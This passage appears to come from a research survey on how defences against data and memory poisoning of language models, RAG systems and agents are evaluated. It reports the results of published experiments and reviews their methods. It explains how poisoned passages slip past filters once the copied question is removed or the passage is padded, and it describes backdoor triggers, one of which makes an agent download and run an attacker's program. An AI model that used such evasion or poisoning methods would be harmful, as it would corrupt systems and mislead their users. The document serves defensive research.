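Part of the confusion comes from how Zou and colleagues released PoisonedRAG. Their files contain only the misleading text, and their code adds the question when it inserts a passage. The same 500 passages therefore have a containment of 0.00 in the files and 1.00 in an attack run with the code. Two teams could both truthfully report testing against PoisonedRAG even if only one had tested poison that contained the question.

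A defence's false-positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report this rate at the operating point, the threshold at which the detector is run, which determines both its misses and its false alarms. Readers can't interpret a low miss rate without the false-positive rate, because a filter could miss nothing by deleting everything. On the financial corpus, for example, the first stage of TrustRAG missed under 1% of the poisoned passages but removed 67% of the clean ones.

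### Removing the copied question

The main experiment concerned RAGuard, a filter with a test aimed at this kind of copying. As described in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), RAGuard fetches 15 passages instead of the usual five, discards the suspicious ones and gives the language model up to five of the rest. It splits each passage in two and flags the passage if the difference in perplexity between the halves is unusually large in either direction, or if either half has unusually high perplexity. It also flags passages unusually similar to the question, since attackers tend to copy the question's wording to get their text retrieved. In each test, "unusually" means more extreme than about 97.5% of a sample of texts from the corpus.

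In their own evaluation on Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues reported that RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG passages and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym found no published code for the filter, so they wrote their own version and ran the following experiment:

1. They took the passages that Zou and colleagues had released for 100 questions, five per question, and put each question back at the front of its passages, as the attack's code does.
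2. They added the passages to a corpus of about 24,000 documents and had a retriever fetch ten candidates for each question.
3. They ran RAGuard and the other defences on those candidates, using 40 of the questions for the evaluation and keeping the rest for training detectors and setting thresholds.
4. They deleted the question from the front of every poisoned passage, changed nothing else, and repeated the retrieval and the filtering.

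The second round of retrieval is necessary because a passage that the retriever no longer fetches can't mislead anyone, even if it would easily get past a filter. The retriever fetched 99% of the poisoned passages for their targets with the question in place, and still fetched 93% without it.

| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate with it | False-positive rate without it |
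|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (re-implemented) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage (re-implemented) | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Crude detector for the copied question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The re-implemented RAGuard caught 81% of the poison when the passages contained the copied question, but only 24% when they didn't, although the false claims were the same. Most of its success had therefore depended on the copied question. Even with the question there, it did worse than the crude detector. Mohanty and colleagues found the same dependence in TriShieldRAG, where the first layer's score fell from 0.5 to 0 once they replaced the copied question with a plausible title.

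The experiment measures the change in miss rate well, because only the copied question differed between the two runs. The 76% miss rate itself shouldn't be read as an estimate for the original RAGuard. The re-implementation had already missed five times as much poison as Cheng and colleagues reported, and the two setups differ in corpus size and retriever, among other things. Cheng and colleagues set their thresholds using 1,000 texts drawn at random from the corpus, while Kumar and Sahaym used clean passages that the retriever had fetched for other questions. Kumar and Sahaym's method is probably fairer, because anything a retriever fetches will be unusually similar to the question.

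Removing the question weakened TrustRAG much less. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for its first stage, which filtered out 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they began with the question and 98.0% when they didn't. Its clustering still works because the five passages planted for each question resemble one another even without the question at the start. That resemblance also results from how Zou and colleagues built the attack, so an experiment that removes only the question can't show whether TrustRAG would catch poisoned passages that don't resemble one another.

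Copying the question does help the attacker, especially in a large corpus. When Kumar and Sahaym used the retriever and the clean passages from the original PoisonedRAG experiments, an average of 4.79 of the top five passages were poisoned when the question was included and 2.40 when it was left out. Leaving it out also lowers the ASR on an undefended system, but an attacker who expected a filter like RAGuard might well accept that to avoid detection.

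### A good ranking with a bad threshold

When a filter works by suspicion scores, researchers often summarise it by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{poison}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{poison}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

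An AUROC of 1 means that every poisoned passage ranks above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing. Suppose a detector flags passages that score above 0.5:

| Passages | Suspicion scores | AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | | 0 of 4 |
| Poisoned, first version | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
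| Poisoned, edited version | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 |

After the edit, the poisoned passage has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.94. But every poisoned passage now scores below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 would catch three of the four without flagging any clean passages.

For RAGuard, removing the copied question damaged the ranking too, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem. The AUROC of the re-implemented version fell from 0.953 to 0.758. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, that version would have missed 22% of the poison before the change and 80% after.

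Kumar and Sahaym's own detector, tested on the medical corpus, is the clearest example of a ranking that holds up while the decisions about which passages to flag go wrong. It is a neural network that scores each passage using features such as its length and its overlap with the question. On ordinary PoisonedRAG text, it caught every poisoned passage without flagging any clean ones. The researchers then padded the short poisoned passages until their lengths were normal for medical abstracts, leaving the false claims in place.

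They first padded passages with sentences from genuine abstracts, which made the passages longer and also filled them with fluent medical prose. To separate these two effects, they used the same sentences with their words shuffled as a placebo, which kept the length and vocabulary but removed the meaning. They also tried padding with made-up words.

| Padding | AUROC | Miss rate at the detector's own threshold | Miss rate if 5% false positives are allowed |
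|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Genuine sentences | 0.880 | 98.5% | 57.0% |
| Shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Made-up words | 0.999 | 97.4% | 0.0% |

When the poisoned passages were padded with made-up words, the detector missed 97% of them, even though it ranked almost all of them above almost every clean passage. Anyone who saw only its AUROC of 0.999 would think the detector was nearly perfect.

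Padding brought the scores below the threshold because the detector had learned to treat short passages as poison. When the researchers retrained it without length as an input, its miss rate on the passages padded with shuffled words fell from 99% to 3%. A model built from decision trees and given the same features as the original missed none of them. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about this detector than about detectors in general. But the same padding also raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from 0% to 83%.

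The placebo also showed that length did not explain why the perplexity filter and RAGuard missed padded poison. Padding with genuine sentences raised the perplexity filter's miss rate from 6% to 36% and RAGuard's from 0% to 52%, but with shuffled words, both missed nothing. Perplexity is an average over the words in a text, so fluent padding lowers it and scrambled padding raises it, largely regardless of the passage's length. Kumar and Sahaym had led an earlier draft with the perplexity filter's failure, but they withdrew that claim.

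If the detector still tends to score poisoned passages above clean ones, an operator can reset the threshold using only clean passages, by choosing the score that 5% of them exceed. The system then loses those 5%, which is on average one clean passage for every two questions if it fetches ten passages per question. Resetting the threshold doesn't help if the detector can no longer rank poisoned passages above clean ones. On the medical corpus, removing both the question and the length cue lowered the AUROC of the researchers' detector to about 0.50, no better than chance. However, the retriever then fetched only 18% of the poisoned passages for their targets, so the attack was also much less effective.

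The cue that matters most depends on the corpus. Removing the question raised the miss rate of the researchers' own detector by 42 percentage points on the financial corpus and 1 point on the medical one. Matching the lengths raised it by 1 point on the financial corpus and 98 points on the medical one. A team that ran only one of these experiments on one corpus could easily have concluded that the detector didn't depend on cues at all.

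### How far these results reach

The evidence comes from four corpora, each with 21,000 to 34,000 documents, roughly a hundredth the size of the full Natural Questions corpus. Only the Natural Questions poison was the original attackers' own text. The researchers used a single retriever, and each miss rate rests on 40 questions. They re-implemented seven of the published defences in the comparison, and also ran the released code for two of those, TrustRAG's first stage and a filter called RAGDefender. The re-implementations could contain errors. In an earlier draft, a mistake in their version of another defence made it appear to block most of the clean corpus.

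False-positive rates can also differ widely between setups. On Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, Cheng and colleagues measured a rate of 55% for TrustRAG, while Kumar and Sahaym measured 15% for TrustRAG's first stage alone.

Containment and length overlap are also poor predictors of how a particular defence's miss rate will change. Kumar and Sahaym compared the predicted and measured changes for 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence, and the prediction had the wrong direction in 40 of them, which is little better than chance. They claim only that the two measures show on which corpora many detectors will look nearly perfect, and with four corpora even that is a hypothesis. A containment of 1.00 is a good reason to repeat a test without the copied question, but it doesn't predict the result. Good values on both measures don't prove that a poison set is free of cues,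 because there may be others that nobody has thought to measure.

### Filters for training data

The same weakness affects filters that screen training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poison in instruction-tuning data, the requests and answers that developers use to train a language model to follow instructions. The attacker wants the trained model to favour a particular entity, and the four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. To a reader, the poisoned examples look like short, ordinary answers to ordinary requests.

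They tested two kinds of filter. One removes examples containing words that are much more common in the data being filtered than in a reference dataset. The other uses a language model to judge each example. Each had a basic version, for a defender who doesn't know what the attack is, and an "oracle" version, for one who knows far more than any real defender would. The oracle judge, for instance, receives a description of the attack and the name of its target.

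Before trying the filters on the new poison, the researchers ran them on several known poisons, which confirmed that the filters could work. The table gives the share of examples each filter removed.

| Data | Version of the filters | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with the trigger "BadMagick" | Basic | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that induce a Hitler persona | Oracle | 100% | 100% |
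| Poison based on Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0% | 100% |
| Two attacks that hide a code in harmless answers | Oracle | Not reported | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data | Basic | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Against the known poisons, the judge caught everything and the word-frequency filter did so in two cases out of three. Against the new one, every filter caught less than 6%. The basic filters also removed 3.6% and 7.8% of harmless data (last row), so they caught poisoned examples at about the rate they would have removed examples from a dataset with no poison in it.

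Draganov and colleagues designed their poison to contain nothing that such filters would recognise. Their result shows that a filter can catch 100% of several quite different known poisons and almost none of a new one. A poison designed this way isn't a typical sample of future attacks, so the result doesn't show how often unfamiliar poison will succeed.

### What remained after filtering

A low catch rate matters only if the poison that gets through still works. To test whether it does, Draganov and colleagues trained four language models on the filtered datasets and asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that name the target. It averaged 0.25% for models trained on clean data.

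| Treatment of the poisoned data | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of examples | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter, basic | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter, oracle | 53% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 53% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 48% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | 36% |

Each average covers 16 training runs, one for every combination of model and target. The random removal in the first row is a sensible baseline because any filter shrinks the dataset, which alone might weaken an attack. Compared with this baseline, the word-frequency filters and the basic judge made almost no difference. Even the judge with information about the attack and the target reduced the ASR by only 8 percentage points.

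Paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites every answer, did noticeably better. It cut the average ASR by about a third, but its effect varied a good deal. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the trained model, paraphrasing reduced the ASR for Reagan from 78% to 24%, while the ASR for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Each figure comes from a single run with 50 questions, so the rise could be chance.

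The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the same poison, for the same four targets, and used it as a filter. No real defender would have such examples before discovering the attack. In GPT-4.1 Mini, the filter eliminated the effect for Stalin, but the ASR was still 34% for Catholicism, 36% for the United Kingdom and 56% for Reagan.

### Thirty targets instead of four

Four targets is a small sample, and the researchers call their choice arbitrary, so they repeated the attack, without defences, for 30 public figures on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. In the largest model, the attack raised the share of answers naming Neil Armstrong by 54 percentage points, and the shares for Nelson Mandela and Leonardo da Vinci by 48 points each. The median increase was 5 points, and for half of the figures it was 4 points or less, which is at most two more answers out of 50.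 The share did not rise for Pablo Picasso, George Orwell or Angela Merkel.

Some of this variation comes from the scoring. For each of the four main targets, the questions asked for a favourite within one category, such as a country or a president. The 30 public figures all shared the same 50 questions. Half of these were about particular roles or talents, such as the greatest mathematician or the greatest explorer, and Taylor Swift would be a strange answer to many of them even from a model heavily biased towards her. An increase of 4 points may therefore understate the change in a model's bias, and the results for public figures can't be compared directly with those for Catholicism or Reagan.

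The figures suggest that targets differ greatly for language models, much as they do for image classifiers, so a filter tested only on Orwell and Picasso would have looked perfect.

The experiments have other limits. In the main ones, every training example was poisoned, but few attackers would control a developer's whole dataset. The effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, so 2,000 mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Adding clean data from a trusted source could therefore weaken the attack, but that may not be enough, since a backdoor version survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing when half its data was clean. The method also suits only datasets in which short answers are desirable. The researchers didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

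A defender can question the model as well as filter the data. When the researchers directly questioned a model with the pro-Reagan poison, a judge found something wrong in every test, compared with 30% of tests for a clean model. Questioning was much less effective against the backdoor version.

### What a test on known poison establishes

Published attacks are still worth testing on. A defence that fails against PoisonedRAG, which is easier to stop because its poison copies the question, is unlikely to stop a harder attack, so the test is an easy way to reject bad ideas. Some attackers will also copy published attacks, because writing new poison takes skill and time. Even those who do adapt may weaken their attack. If they left out the question, for example, the retriever would rank their poison lower.

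A good result on published poison shows that a defence protects against attackers who reuse that poison. How useful this is depends on how many attackers do so, which none of these experiments measured. Applying the result to attackers who write their own text requires a reason to think the defence responds to something they would have to keep, such as the false claim itself. One way to look for such a reason is to repeat the test with the known cues removed.

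Even a claim about copied poison needs to specify whether the attacker ran the released PoisonedRAG code or uploaded the text from the released files. The code puts the question at the front of each passage, and the re-implemented RAGuard would catch 81% of the passages inserted this way. It would catch 24% if the attacker uploaded the text from the files, which contain the same passages without the question.

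## The victim the attack is tried on

The same poison can succeed against one system and fail against another. Dash and colleagues ran the same language model in two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, at their default settings, and tried to poison each agent's memory. On average, the poison got into memory in 34% of tests on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES, which saves notes much more readily. Once there, it affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. HERMES loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw uses its memory only when the agent decides to search it. For the five kinds of attack that apply to both agents, multiplying the two rates for each kind and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 44% on HERMES.

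Neither agent had a defence, so a low ASR can come from the victim alone.

### What a victim setup fixes

When the poison is in training data, the victim setup includes the type of network, whether researchers train it from scratch or fine-tune it (train an existing model further on new data), and whether they use data augmentation, such as randomly cropping and mirroring the training pictures. For a RAG system, it includes the retriever, the language model and the number of passages the model reads. For an agent with memory, it also includes which model decides what to store, what the memory already contains, how many memories the agent reads at once, and what users later ask.

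A defence can look better than it is when researchers test it on a victim that is unusually vulnerable to the attack. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on the test victim but only 10% of the time on the systems people use, and a defence lowers both rates to 5%. The researchers can report a fall of 85 percentage points, but the rate falls by only 5 points for people who install the defence.

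Second, the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, planted false memories in five agents, each running on four language models. The memories changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time on average, but only 42% for one agent running on a small Llama model. That agent often asked for more information or used the wrong tools, so it struggled to carry out any request, including the attacker's. If researchers tested a defence on such an agent and took the baseline from a more capable one, readers would credit the defence with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

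An undefended baseline on the same victim reveals this second problem but not the first, because on an exposed victim the attack does succeed 90% of the time without the defence and less often with it.

### Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way

The best historical evidence on exposed victims comes from image classifiers. By 2020, several poisoning attacks had high published success rates, but their inventors had measured them in different setups. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated four of these setups as faithfully as they could. They ran 100 trials of each with randomly chosen targets, then changed the setups one part at a time.

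Two of the attacks, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, are designed to make the model mislabel one particular picture. The other two plant a backdoor triggered by a small patch.

| Setup | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original experiments | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training, with augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
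| ResNet-18, a widely used network, as the victim | 4% | 88% (unchanged) | 80% | 18% |
| Black-box: a network unlike the attacker's | 4% | 16% | 86% (unchanged) | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on data new to the model | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Target picture mirrored | 7% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the two entries marked as unchanged, the original setup already met the condition. Every other black-box result was below 20%, because these attacks worked well only when the attacker made the poison on the same kind of network as the victim's.

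None of these changes was meant as a defence. Most researchers already used augmentation to make classifiers more accurate, yet standard training with augmentation reduced the clean-label backdoor's ASR from 86% to 1%. A perfect defence would have lowered ASR by 86 points in the original setup, but by only one point on a classifier trained in the standard way. The original victims were also poor classifiers. The network in the Feature Collision setup labelled only 74% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95% for a ResNet-18 trained with augmentation.

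The last row of the table concerns the images given to the victim after training. An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a particular car has to make the poison from a photograph of it, but the camera will record the car from other angles and in different light. Schwarzschild and colleagues had no second photographs of their targets, so they mirrored the originals, which is a much milder change. Even mirroring reduced Feature Collision's ASR from 92% to 7%.

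They also tested the pairs of classes used in the original Feature Collision and Convex Polytope experiments. Feature Collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs, and Convex Polytope 83% and 88%. They write that success rates change dramatically when the pairs are chosen at random, but these differences are more modest, and the second could easily be chance. In both cases, the original pair was harder to attack. The choice of network and training method mattered far more in these experiments than the choice of classes.

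The size of the training set mattered too, even when the share of poison stayed at 1%. As the set grew from 500 pictures to 50,000, Convex Polytope's ASR fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a standard benchmark to make attacks comparable. Every attack faces the same randomly drawn targets, may alter each picture only slightly, and is tested on networks trained by the same recipe. The benchmark tests training from scratch and fine-tuning separately, and the fine-tuning tests include victims that the attacker has never seen. When the networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, *Witches' Brew*, averaged 26%, but that average combines 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on a second network and 8% on a third. A defence that stopped *Witches' Brew* completely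 would therefore lower its success rate by 45 points on ResNet-18 but by only 8 on the third network.

### Six earlier memories

An agent's memory changes as people use it, so a test on a newly installed agent may be a poor guide to one that has been running for months. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. The agent keeps past questions, along with the code it wrote to answer them, in a memory that all staff share. For each new question, it reads up to three of the most similar entries.

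The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions containing a false note that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. If the agent later follows the note, a doctor who asks about the first patient will get the second patient's data. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, one test question (about the length of a stay in intensive care) and 50 versions of the attack prompt. They ran the attack on an empty memory, then on one already holding six ordinary entries: four general health questions and two about the first patient.

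| Model | Measure | Empty memory | Six earlier memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ASR | 62% | 6.67% |
| | Injection rate | 100% | 26.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 52.94% | 0% |
| | Injection rate | 100% | 99.95% |

On GPT-4o-mini, the ASR fell by 55 percentage points without any defence, about the same drop as TrustRAG achieved against PoisonedRAG in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The attacks are different, so the comparison is not evidence of how good TrustRAG is, but it shows that a few ordinary entries can lower an ASR as much as a successful defence.

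The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. On GPT-4o-mini, Sunil and colleagues think the ordinary entries about the patient kept the false note out of the three entries the agent read. The retriever compares texts character by character, and the false note is a poorer match because it contains a second patient number that the doctor's question lacks. On Llama, the agent almost always retrieved the false note, but it never changed the answer, perhaps because the model copied the correct examples beside it.

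The experiment is too narrow to show how well ordinary memories protect an agent. It covers one pair of patients and one question, and the 50 prompts are variations on a single idea, so they are far from independent. Rates of 52.94% and 6.67% are impossible with 50 attempts, so they must come from a different number of attempts. On Llama, questions kept accumulating in the memory during the test, so the 0% rate doesn't show the effect of six entries alone.

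The protection also depended on how many memories the agent read. In a further test with the same six entries but four attack prompts instead of two, the ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 6% with three memories, 20% with five and 38% with ten. The corresponding rates on Llama were 0%, 13% and 27%.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, where the memory would hold far more entries. But presumably only entries about the same patient compete with the poisoned ones, and a newly admitted patient would have none.

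### What happened to the two defences

Sunil and colleagues also built two defences. One checks the agent's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. The other, memory sanitisation, gives each possible memory a trust score and stores only those that score highly. They report no separate result for the first defence and no ASR for either, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the defences would have reduced the number of wrong answers. For sanitisation, they report what the agent stored during a run of 101 attack prompts.

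With GPT-4o-mini, sanitisation rejected all 23 candidate memories. This kept out any poison but left the agent with an empty memory, the state in which the attack had worked best in the earlier experiment. Any poison that did get past this filter would have had no ordinary entries to compete with.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, sanitisation accepted 82 of 151 possible memories and gave each a perfect trust score of 1.0. Fifty-four of these were malicious. A second filter, which checks trust scores when the agent reads its memory, would have removed none of them.

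The same model ran the agent and judged its memories, so changing the victim's model also changed the defence. A team that tested only GPT-4o-mini could have reported that the defence let no poison into memory. Part of the sanitiser's trust score also came from comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which is help that no hospital could provide.

### The questions users ask later

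Poison can also succeed in a memory that already holds many entries. Torres and colleagues first gave their agents a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar entries, and the poison still got into memory about 98% of the time.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that keep notes about their users. The attacker hides text in a document that the user later shares with the assistant, to make it store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. For most models, already having ordinary memories made little difference to how often the assistant stored the false one. In one setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro stored it more often with ordinary memories (39%) than without them (19%).

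This is consistent with the hospital results on GPT-4o-mini, where the ordinary entries seem to have mattered when the agent read its memory. But Pulipaka and colleagues tested that stage too. They mixed the poison with 40 to 60 ordinary memories and had a retriever that matches texts by meaning fetch only five. For later questions on a related subject, the poison was among the five at least 90% of the time. Ordinary memories therefore protect some systems much less than others.

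The attack's success depended most on what the user asked next. Half of the later conversations were on a subject close to the planted memory, and half were unrelated. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant stored the memory, retrieved it in a new session and acted on it. Another language model chose which memories to retrieve. In the table, "behaviour" tests cover what the assistant tells the user, and "action" tests cover what it does with tools.

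| Model | Behaviour, close | Behaviour, unrelated | Action, close | Action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 1% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 1% | 66% | 3% |

On the behaviour tests, the same attack on the same undefended models succeeded 41–74% of the time with close questions and 0–1% with unrelated ones. The overall rate is the product of the rates at the three stages, so it is possible to see where the attacks failed. For GPT-5.4, the behaviour figures are

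$$\text{close: } 0.94 \times 0.957 \times 0.456 \approx 0.41$$

$$\text{unrelated: } 1.00 \times 0.06 \times 0.167 \approx 0.01$$

The assistant stored the false memory in nearly every case. When asked unrelated questions, it retrieved the memory only 6 times in 100 and acted on it once. If researchers tested a defence mainly on such questions, they would find an attack success rate near zero whether or not the defence worked.

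Unrelated questions aren't always safe, though. Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the model that chose the memories with the retriever that matches by meaning, which always returns a fixed number of them. The estimated success rate on unrelated action tests then rose to between 10% and 28% for four of the models. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored too few of these memories for an estimate.) Requests to an agent tend to resemble one another, so an instruction about handling files can match many tasks unrelated to the attacker's goal.

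The effect of a defence also varied between models. One defence adds a warning to the assistant's standing instructions not to save memories solely because a document says so. On the behaviour tests, it cut the share of attacks that got into memory from 89% to 0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 99% to 97% on GPT-5.4. Another defence, which marks the document as untrusted, cut the share from nearly 100% to 5% on GPT-5.5, but only from 99% to 70% on GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company. Researchers could therefore report either defence as a near-complete success or a failure, depending on which model they attacked.

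These assistants were reconstructions, based partly on leaked copies of the companies' instructions to their models. The researchers therefore also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the memory on each site. This shows that the attack doesn't depend on the reconstruction, but it isn't an estimate of the usual success rate, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded.

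### Testing the undefended victim in its realistic state

Given these results, researchers should run the victim without the defence, in the state in which people would use it, and compare the defended victim with that baseline. An image classifier would have a modern network and standard training. The hospital agent would have ordinary entries in its memory, so its baseline attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini would be about 7% rather than 62%. If researchers compared a defended agent that had those entries with an undefended one that had none, they would credit the defence with a 55-point fall that the entries had caused.

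The two agents should receive the same ordinary inputs, but they shouldn't necessarily start with the same memory, because a defence can change what an agent remembers. Torres and colleagues tested their own defence, which screens memories when the agent stores them and again when it reads them. Each defended agent built its memory of the simulated week with the defence's storage rules already on. With the strictest rules, the attack's overall success rate averaged less than 12% on three of the four language models and 20% on Llama, and the agents were nearly as good at their ordinary tasks as before. This comparison is fairer than one with an empty memory, though the week was simulated and the attack was not designed to get past the defence.

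A realistic state also includes a realistic mix of later questions, but averaging over them can mislead, as it can with targets. If one question in ten were close to the planted memory, the average ASR for GPT-5.4 on the behaviour tests would be about 5%, even though the attack would succeed 41% of the time on the questions the attacker cares about. Researchers should report results separately for close and unrelated questions, and for agents with a little and a lot in memory.

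Exposed victims are still useful as positive controls. Because the attack reached an ASR of 62% on the hospital agent with an empty memory, the 7% with ordinary entries is much less likely to come from a mistake in staging the attack.

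## The size and content of the corpus

Six ordinary memories were enough to change how often the attack on the hospital agent worked. Real training datasets and document collections hold far more clean material, and researchers can rarely reproduce all of it, so they test on something smaller. They can then match either the number of poisoned items that a real attacker could plant or the share of the data that those items would make up, but not both. An attacker who plants 250 documents in a dataset of a billion controls 0.000025% of it. In a test dataset of a million, 250 documents would make up 0.025%, and matching the original share would mean planting a quarter of one document.

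### Number and share in training data

For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter far more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns) from scratch. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models were given more clean text, as is usual in practice, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

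The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

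An attacker needed only 250 documents to poison the largest model. If researchers had tested only the smallest model and reported the dose as a share of its training data, they would have concluded that an attacker needs 0.0035% of any model's training data. For the largest model, that is about 5,400 documents, so they would have overstated the protection that a large dataset gives by a factor of more than 20.

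Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These backdoors are simple, however, and the researchers didn't test whether they survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, and the rate varied with how the researchers had spread the poison through the earlier training.

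A more complicated behaviour needed much more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the model as an agent on clean data. The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, when the trigger was made of rare characters.

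| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | Not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work, but the same number had no effect here. Document length may explain part of the difference, because 250 of these documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. But 2,500 of them, containing about 500,000 tokens, also had almost no effect.

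Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains the success rates in the last column. All three models had the same number of poisoned documents, and the model with the highest success rate had neither the largest nor the smallest share. However, each rate comes from a single training run, and repeated runs can differ a lot. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, three runs of the largest model had success rates ranging from 4% to 20%.

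Other attacks do depend on the share of the data that is poisoned, including the one that Draganov and colleagues used on instruction-tuning data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites two more examples. In one, a backdoor failed when poison made up less than about 5% of the human preference data used to train a model. In the other, a model picked up a bias from data written by a biased model, but the effect nearly vanished when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model.

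An attacker may also want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share ε of its training text is poison. The proportional rise Δ roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The values of *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training. But each comparison kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number of poisoned tokens rose in proportion to their share. The power law therefore can't show whether the number or the share causes the damage.

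### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, in reply to requests that mentioned another name or no name. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the first 5,000 lists alone did not make the model answer in German.

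With the total held at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 59% when poison made up 30% of the data, and 0% again when all the data was poisoned.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so nothing in the data links German to the name in particular. Clean examples of the same task without the name supply that contrast. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

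$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

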